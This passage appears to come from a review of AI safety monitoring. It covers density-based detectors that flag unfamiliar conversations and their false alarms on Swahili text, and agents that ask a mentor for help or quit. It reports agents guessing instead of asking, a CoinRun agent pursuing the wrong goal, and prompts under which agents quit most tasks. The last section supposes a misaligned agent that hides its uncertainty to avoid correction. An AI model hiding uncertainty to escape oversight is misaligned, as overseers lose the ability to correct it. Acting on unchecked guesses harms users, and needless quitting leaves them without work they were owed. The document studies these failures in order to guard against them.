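That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison puts varied training data at a disadvantage. Each of the six guards is allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations, for a combined total of up to 6%, while the single guard is limited to 1%. In the table, adding training data raised average recall by about 20 points, compared with 8 for adding both detectors. Some of that gain comes from similarities between failures, such as the two kinds of deception about tools, but a real developer would benefit from such similarities too. A developer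 who can collect examples of related failures should probably do so first and use density-based detectors for the remaining failures. The published results do not show how much the detectors would add to a guard with this broader training.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies to safe conversations that resemble the training data. To test the monitors on harmless but unfamiliar text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds unchanged.

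| System (Gemma 2 9B) | Published average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard with a model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis version flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili but caught only 1.8% of the insecure code. Perplexity provided most of the gain in recall with far fewer false alarms. Adding the Mahalanobis detector to the perplexity version raised average recall by 2.6 points and the share of Swahili flagged by 87 points.

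(The stated uncertainty in the second row came from a model that the researchers had trained to follow instructions. They asked it how certain it was that the assistant in each conversation had behaved well.)

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector reduced the share flagged to 7.6% without changing average recall. The researchers take this as evidence that developers can remove such false alarms "very easily" after checking that the conversations are benign.

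A simplified example shows how a few examples can have a large effect. Suppose one direction in activation space separates Swahili from English. The detector is fitted to 9,980 English conversations, whose values in this direction have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every Swahili conversation has a value of 100. The squared distance of a Swahili conversation is then 100² / 1 = 10,000. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data moves the mean only to 0.2 but raises the variance to about 21, because they are so far from the mean. The squared distance falls to 99.8² / 21, or about 475. More generally, if a language makes up a share f of the data, a typical text in that language has a squared distance of at most about 1/f in this direction.

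The wider variance would also make harmful Swahili conversations less unusual to the detector, so the system would depend more on the guard to catch them. Feng and colleagues did not test any such conversations. The guard's 0% false positive rate is not reassuring, because a guard that could not recognise harm in Swahili at all would also have a rate of 0%.

Even after the correction, Swahili speakers would face a false positive rate more than seven times the 1% rate for familiar English conversations. The gap could be larger in real use, because the test conversations and presumably the 20 examples were translations of similar English chats. People who write in Swahili may discuss other subjects, use slang or switch between languages in one message.

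The developer also has to notice the problem, and would probably miss it by watching only the overall false positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is in Swahili, flagging 97.8% of the Swahili conversations raises the overall rate only from 1% to about 1.1%, even though the monitor has become useless for those users. Fixing the problem requires someone who can read the language and confirm that the conversations are harmless. This is a small job for one widely spoken language, but the developer would have to repeat it for hundreds of languages and dialects, and the smallest ones have the fewest reviewers and the fewest users to report a fault.

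Trained guard models can have similar trouble. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on multilingual data built to stop it treating non-Latin scripts as a sign of danger. False alarms caused by the script became less common but were still its most common type of error. *CREST* (2025) proposes a way to avoid collecting examples in every language. It sorts 100 languages into groups, trains a guard on 13 widely used ones drawn from those groups, and relies on similarities within each group to cover the rest. Such a guard could judge harm in languages absent from its safety training. Adding 20 harmless examples to a density-based detector cannot teach it to do this.

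### Other tests of monitors that read activations

Density-based monitors can raise as many false alarms on harmless English as on Swahili. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) presents such monitors for six open models, each built using about 206,000 safe examples. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into 16,384 features, of which only around 100 are active for a typical text. The monitor sorts safe texts into clusters and measures how far a new text is from the centre of its nearest cluster. The simpler of the paper's two versions counts only the features most often active in safe texts.

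On the five larger models, the two versions had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 when the harmless test texts came from familiar sources. Plain Mahalanobis distance was nearly as good on most models. A classifier trained on harmful examples reached 0.97 to 0.99, but its training examples included the kinds of harm in the test.

The researchers then ran the simpler version on harmless English text from two new sources, a test of everyday reasoning and a collection of ordinary requests for help. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new text, depending on the model. Its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 when the harmless examples included the new text, so on some models it usually ranked harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text.

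Chen and colleagues corrected this by labelling 1% of the harmful texts and 1% of the new harmless ones, then rescaling the score separately in each cluster. Harmful and harmless texts tended to fall in different clusters, so the monitor could flag fewer harmless texts and still catch harmful ones. The simpler version then flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text, and its AUROC rose to at least 0.96.

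This agrees with the Swahili result that a little labelled data can remove many false alarms, but 1% of these collections was still roughly 3,000 harmful texts and 500 harmless ones. The researchers tested the correction on more text from the same sources, so it might not help with a new source or a new kind of attack. They advise against using such monitors alone and warn that an operator who gets too many false alarms may loosen the threshold and miss real harm.

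Trained classifiers fail differently on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes trained to detect malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The MOOD guard's recall dropped similarly, from 90.8% on familiar harm to 31.3% on the seven other failures.

The earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested several detectors, including the density-based Mahalanobis distance, on models deliberately trained to have quirks. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but here too, none did well across all the models and tasks.

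*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to both the safe and the unsafe training examples and flags the input as unfamiliar only if it is far from both. This keeps unfamiliarity separate from harm, so a system could block a known attack but send an input in an unknown language to a reviewer. A high score from MOOD's weighted sum, by contrast, can mean either that an input is unfamiliar or that it is harmful.

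### What to do with 10,000 flags

Serious failures are rare in real use, so even a 1% false positive rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, of which 100 contain a failure. At 45.7% recall, the best MOOD system flags about 46 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 220 is correct.

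The guard alone would catch about 39 failures at the same false positive rate, so the detectors add seven correct flags per million conversations. If all 100 failures were of unfamiliar kinds, the guard would catch 39 with the detectors and 31 without them.

These figures also assume that all harmless traffic resembles the training data. If 5% of it were as unlike that data as Swahili is, the system would flag nearly 50,000 more harmless conversations. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. MOOD's 2,160 safe test conversations are too few to measure a rate that low.

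Whether 10,000 false flags are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged conversations. Feng and colleagues mention blocking the response or reporting the conversation to the developer. Blocking would interrupt about 220 conversations for each failure it stopped, which makes sense only if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Human review is gentler on users, but at three minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take 500 hours. That is practical for a small, high-risk service but not for a chatbot with millions of conversations a day. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents has needed far fewer reviews. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, which went to staff for review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the most severe level. A 1% false positive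 rate would have produced at least 100,000 alerts for every ten million runs. OpenAI says its monitor caught every incident that employees reported separately, but nobody knows how many failures both the monitor and the employees missed.

A more expensive model can handle many more false alarms than people can. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a cheap classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a more expensive one, and a later version that flags only 0.05% of production traffic. In the example with a million conversations, suppose a second model checks the flagged conversations and confirms 80% of the real failures and 0.5% of the harmless ones. People could easily review what remained, about 37 correct flags and 50 false ones.

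That 80% is optimistic if the second model has the same gaps in its training as the guard, because it would then mark as safe the unfamiliar failures that the density-based detector had found. The rule for choosing which conversations to pass on also matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system in which a probe decides clear cases and passes those that score between two thresholds to a language model that takes more compute. If the probe confidently scored a lie about a playlist as safe, it would never reach the language model. A separate density-based threshold could pass on such a conversation if it looked unusual enough, regardless of the probe's confidence.

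Logging the flagged conversations takes the fewest resources, and the developer can sample the log later to find gaps in the training data. Suppose 1,000 of the million conversations are in Swahili, and the best MOOD system flags about 11,000 in total. A random sample of 500 flags would contain about 44 harmless Swahili conversations and only two real failures. The developer would soon discover the problem with Swahili, but would need a much larger sample to learn a lot about new kinds of failure.

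## Agents that ask for help or quit in unfamiliar situations

A developer who finds a failure in a log of flagged conversations may find it only after the harm has happened. This delay matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, because some actions can't be undone. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move all their Bitcoin to the wallet address saved in a note. The note contains two addresses, and if the agent picks the wrong one, the user permanently loses the money.

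### When to ask

A system that answers single questions decides once per question whether to route it away, but an agent faces that decision before every action, and small risks add up. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

An agent also needs to ask at the right time. It has no reason to ask which address to use until it opens the note, and the answer is useless after the transfer. An agent that asked about every possible problem at the start would waste the user's time on questions it could have answered itself.

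*Knowing When to Ask for Help* treats deciding when to hand over a task as an optimal stopping problem. At each step, the model compares the expected value of handing over now with that of continuing, which includes the option of handing over later. A rule that ignored this option would undervalue continuing and hand over too soon. The method requires the model's confidence to be calibrated.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error and can get stuck, for example when a robot arm pushes an object off a table. Its algorithm learns to recognise and avoid such states, and asks for help if the agent enters one. Asking afterwards works for the robot because a person can put the object back, but an agent that sends Bitcoin has to ask first because the payment can't be reversed.

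### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels where the coin was always next to the right-hand wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the wall. They could still jump gaps and avoid enemies, but they were pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

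Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could do better by asking a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked, the mentor chose the first agent's action for that time step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking.

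Five of their trigger scores were calculated from the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible actions. One, for example, triggered a request for help when the highest probability was unusually low compared with those in training. All five improved on the agent alone, but the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

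The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, a detector that learns a tight sphere around familiar data and scores new data by their distance from the sphere's centre. It did slightly better than the action probabilities when it used the screen image, and clearly better when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen. But asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each time step, did about as well as Deep-SVDD and much better than the action probabilities. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early in the level.

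### A loose time limit

Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, worked on that experiment and on an unpublished 2026 follow-up. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports that a single request for help in the follow-up handed the rest of the level to the mentor. The baseline asked for help at the start of randomly chosen levels. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble method did not beat it. Two simple methods did best. One asked when the agent's highest action probability was low, and the other decided at random at each time step whether to ask.

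The random method works like a loose time limit. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, the chance that it has asked is 39% by step 50 and 87% by step 200. A level ends early if the agent happens to run into the coin, so most requests come on levels where it has missed the coin. Plaut compares this to asking for help after working on a task for a while without solving it.

Action probabilities probably did better in the follow-up because the mentor's role changed. When an agent asks for help at the wall, a single step back towards the coin does little good if the agent then turns round again, but a mentor that keeps control can take the agent all the way back.

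Both methods benefit from the fact that running to the wall does no harm in this game. Plaut suggests testing a version in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. Waiting until the agent has spent too long on a level would then often be too late.

### Why unusual-image detectors miss the coin

The coin takes up only a few pixels, while changes to backgrounds, ground colours and monsters affect much more of the screen. A detector that flags unusual images can therefore react to harmless changes in scenery and miss an important change involving the coin.

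To find out how well any method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for asking for help directly on the test levels, which a developer could not normally do. Both did far better than the earlier methods. With the rule based on the screen image, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule based on the agent's internal representation, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The problem with this second rule was that it had learned to request help near ledges, where many of the coins were.

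The researchers concluded that the agent's representation did not include the coin. Running right had always earned the reward in training, so the agent could earn it without locating the coin. The image classifier that failed to detect dogs had a similar gap.

Even with a better detector, an agent would still need a person to tell it whether something unfamiliar matters. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that trained on an uncluttered counter and then encounters a vase. A detector can show that the vase is new, but the robot's training doesn't establish whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral, so the robot has to ask.

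More varied training can remove a particular ambiguity about an agent's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. However, the developer has to know in advance that the coin's position will change. Plaut argues that no training set can cover every situation an agent will meet. The expert that an agent asks for help may also be unfamiliar. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for agents that have no contact with the expert during training.

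### A guarantee for agents that ask

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every kind of action to see what works. Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to no reward forever, so an agent that can learn only by trying them has to guess which to take.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that an agent with a mentor can avoid this guess under certain conditions. In their model, the agent receives T inputs one after another. For each, it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether,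 so two steps with payoffs of 0.99 and 0.98 give about 0.97. The agent never observes the payoffs. Its regret is

mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe − agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent has to judge which inputs are similar enough for it to reuse the mentor's advice. The researchers assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor would choose for input x′ is almost as safe for a similar input x:

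|payoff for x of the mentor's action for x − payoff for x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Here L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually apply to a 3.1 mm spot. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known set that an ordinary algorithm could learn if no mistake were catastrophic.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen differently. At other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights. It follows that policy only if the mentor has shown the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

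Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the agent takes a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm asks for help on a random 10% of steps and treats an input as familiar only if it is within 0.0001 of an earlier one. It also asks for help on roughly 10,000 unfamiliar inputs. It makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total added risk is about 1%. Over a trillion steps, the rate of questions would fall to about 1% and the total added risk to about 0.01%.

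For inputs with n dimensions, the regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both approach zero as the number of steps T grows, but very slowly when n is large. Cutting the rate of questions to a tenth takes a million times as many steps with one dimension and 10^42 times as many with ten.

An agent that did nothing might avoid catastrophe, but it would not be useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with irreversible moves and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a disaster the agent causes counts against it even if it acts well afterward. The average gap per step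 and the rate of questions both approach zero.

### What fails without each assumption

Without a mentor, the agent must again guess between Heaven and Hell. With an unsafe mentor, the theorem still holds but guarantees little, because regret measures only how much worse the agent does than the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

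Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, even when the input is familiar. An agent that asked for help only occasionally would therefore have to copy the mentor's policy without mistakes. The researchers proved that this is impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a learnable set.

If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, local generalization does not help enough. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't use advice about one section in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, and the agent asks in 1,000 sections. In the others it has to guess between two actions. A wrong guess adds only 0.0025% to the risk of catastrophe on average, but after about 450,000 wrong guesses the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided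 catastrophe, whereas the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In CoinRun, a level with a moved coin may look almost identical to a familiar one even though the agent's usual action is now wrong. An agent that measured similarity by comparing screen images would fail to ask for help.

### A safe default action instead of a mentor

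A mentor may be unavailable or too busy to answer, as Waymo's staff were during the blackout. Plaut argues that companies should not deploy high-stakes agents that they cannot at least partly supervise, but recognises that commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has a safe default action but no mentor. At each step, the agent either commits to a policy it learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut measure unfamiliarity as distance from a point where committing is known to give a positive reward. They assume that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

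They first proved that some caution is necessary. If inputs can be so extreme that their average distance from familiar ones is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. But caution cannot help when every input is very far from familiar ones. Committing might then earn 1 every time, or a single attempt might lose more than the agent could earn back in the whole run. The agent cannot find out which without taking that risk.

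The algorithm explores only within a trusted region around the familiar point and abstains everywhere else. It divides the region into small bins and keeps committing in each one until it has enough evidence that doing so is harmful there. Suppose the average reward in a bin is −3 after two attempts, with a margin of error of 3.4. The true average could still be positive, so the agent tries again. If the average is still −3 after ten attempts, the margin has shrunk to about 1.5, and the agent abstains in that bin from then on.

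For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average loss per step compared with the best possible choices approaches zero, though this can again take a very long time. With one-dimensional inputs that rarely fall outside the trusted region and all constants set to 1, the bound on this loss is about 1.9 per step over a million steps. An agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 per step by the same measure. Over a trillion steps, the bound falls to about 0.08.

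The algorithm needs to know L and how noisy the rewards are, and it assumes that inputs are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. The theoretical model also has no permanent errors, since a long enough run could make up for any single loss. In practice, a safe default can also be hard to find. For example, a robotaxi that abstains by stopping in an intersection can block an ambulance.

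### Telling language-model agents to quit

Bonagiri and colleagues tested a simple kind of abstention on 12 language models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users mean no harm, but their instructions leave out important details, and the simulator creates situations likely to cause mistakes.

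Each model attempted the tasks with three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention quitting. The simple prompt told the agent that it could quit at any time. The detailed prompt told it that it must quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences for any available action or needed more information to proceed safely, but not if it could first gather more information safely. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

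In the Bitcoin example, the agent with the baseline prompt sent the money to the first address. With the simple prompt, it noted the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the detailed prompt, it stopped and asked the user to confirm the address.

The simple prompt raised safety by an average of 0.17 points and the detailed one by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by 0.01 and 0.03. The table compares the detailed prompt with the baseline for some of the models:

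| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | +0.29 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Average of all 12 | 25% | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The average loss of helpfulness came from the six proprietary models, which lost 0.10 points of helpfulness and gained 0.64 points of safety. The six open models gained only 0.15 points of safety, and their helpfulness rose by 0.04.

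Claude 4 Sonnet could quit most tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, partly because its baseline helpfulness score was about 1, which the grading instructions describe as a small chance of having done what the user wanted. The safety score also favours quitting, because an agent that stops before doing anything risky gets the full 3 points.

Every task in ToolEmu is risky, so the experiment does not show how often the prompt makes agents quit safe tasks. If risky tasks are rare in practice, most of the tasks an agent quits could be safe. Plaut adds that the improvement might come from telling the agent to be careful rather than from the option to quit. Testing a prompt that asks for caution without mentioning quitting could separate the two effects.

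### Coding agents that guess instead of asking

Unlike quitting, asking a good question can let an agent finish the task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how well four leading models of early 2026 do this. They added three to five gaps, such as missing details or contradictory instructions, to each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick".

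The agents could question a simulated colleague, which supplied the missing information only if a question addressed one of the gaps. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved within three attempts and the percentage of gaps it resolved by asking.

| Model | Database tasks: all information given | Database tasks: agent must ask | Gaps resolved | Programming tasks: all information given | Programming tasks: agent must ask | Gaps resolved |
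|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

The GPT models seldom asked questions and instead acted on their own assumptions. On database tasks, Gemini resolved many more gaps than the GPT models did, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude resolved about as many gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. On programming tasks, Claude's share of relevant questions fell to 26%.

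The number of solved tasks falls so steeply partly because an agent must resolve every gap to succeed. If Claude had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual result on database tasks. The share of relevant questions may also be too harsh a measure, because a sensible question about anything other than a planted gap counts as irrelevant.

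Agents usually had to start work before they could see what was missing. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Screening only the user's initial request would miss most of these gaps.

To score asking as a whole, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues combined the share of relevant questions, P, with the share of gaps resolved, R:

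score = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a precision of 8% and a recall of 80%. Its score is 14.5%, so asking about everything leads to a low score. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score led it to ask better questions and solve more tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database work.

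### Would a misaligned agent ask?

An agent whose goals conflict with its developers' might avoid asking for help, because a request gives people a chance to correct it. Plaut accepts that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, but he intends the method as part of the training that makes an agent aligned, not as a way to catch a misaligned agent after deployment. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, so that it has an incentive to ask for help to learn more about that objective.

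This answers the objection only if training produces that kind of uncertainty. The CoinRun agent had no incentive to deceive anyone, but it ran past the coin without asking for help because nothing in its training had made it uncertain about its goal. The coding experiment shows that developers can train a model to ask more useful questions, but the missing information in that experiment concerned details of the task. Nobody has shown that the same training would lead an agent to ask whether it is pursuing the right goal, or to accept an answer that conflicts with the goal it has learned.
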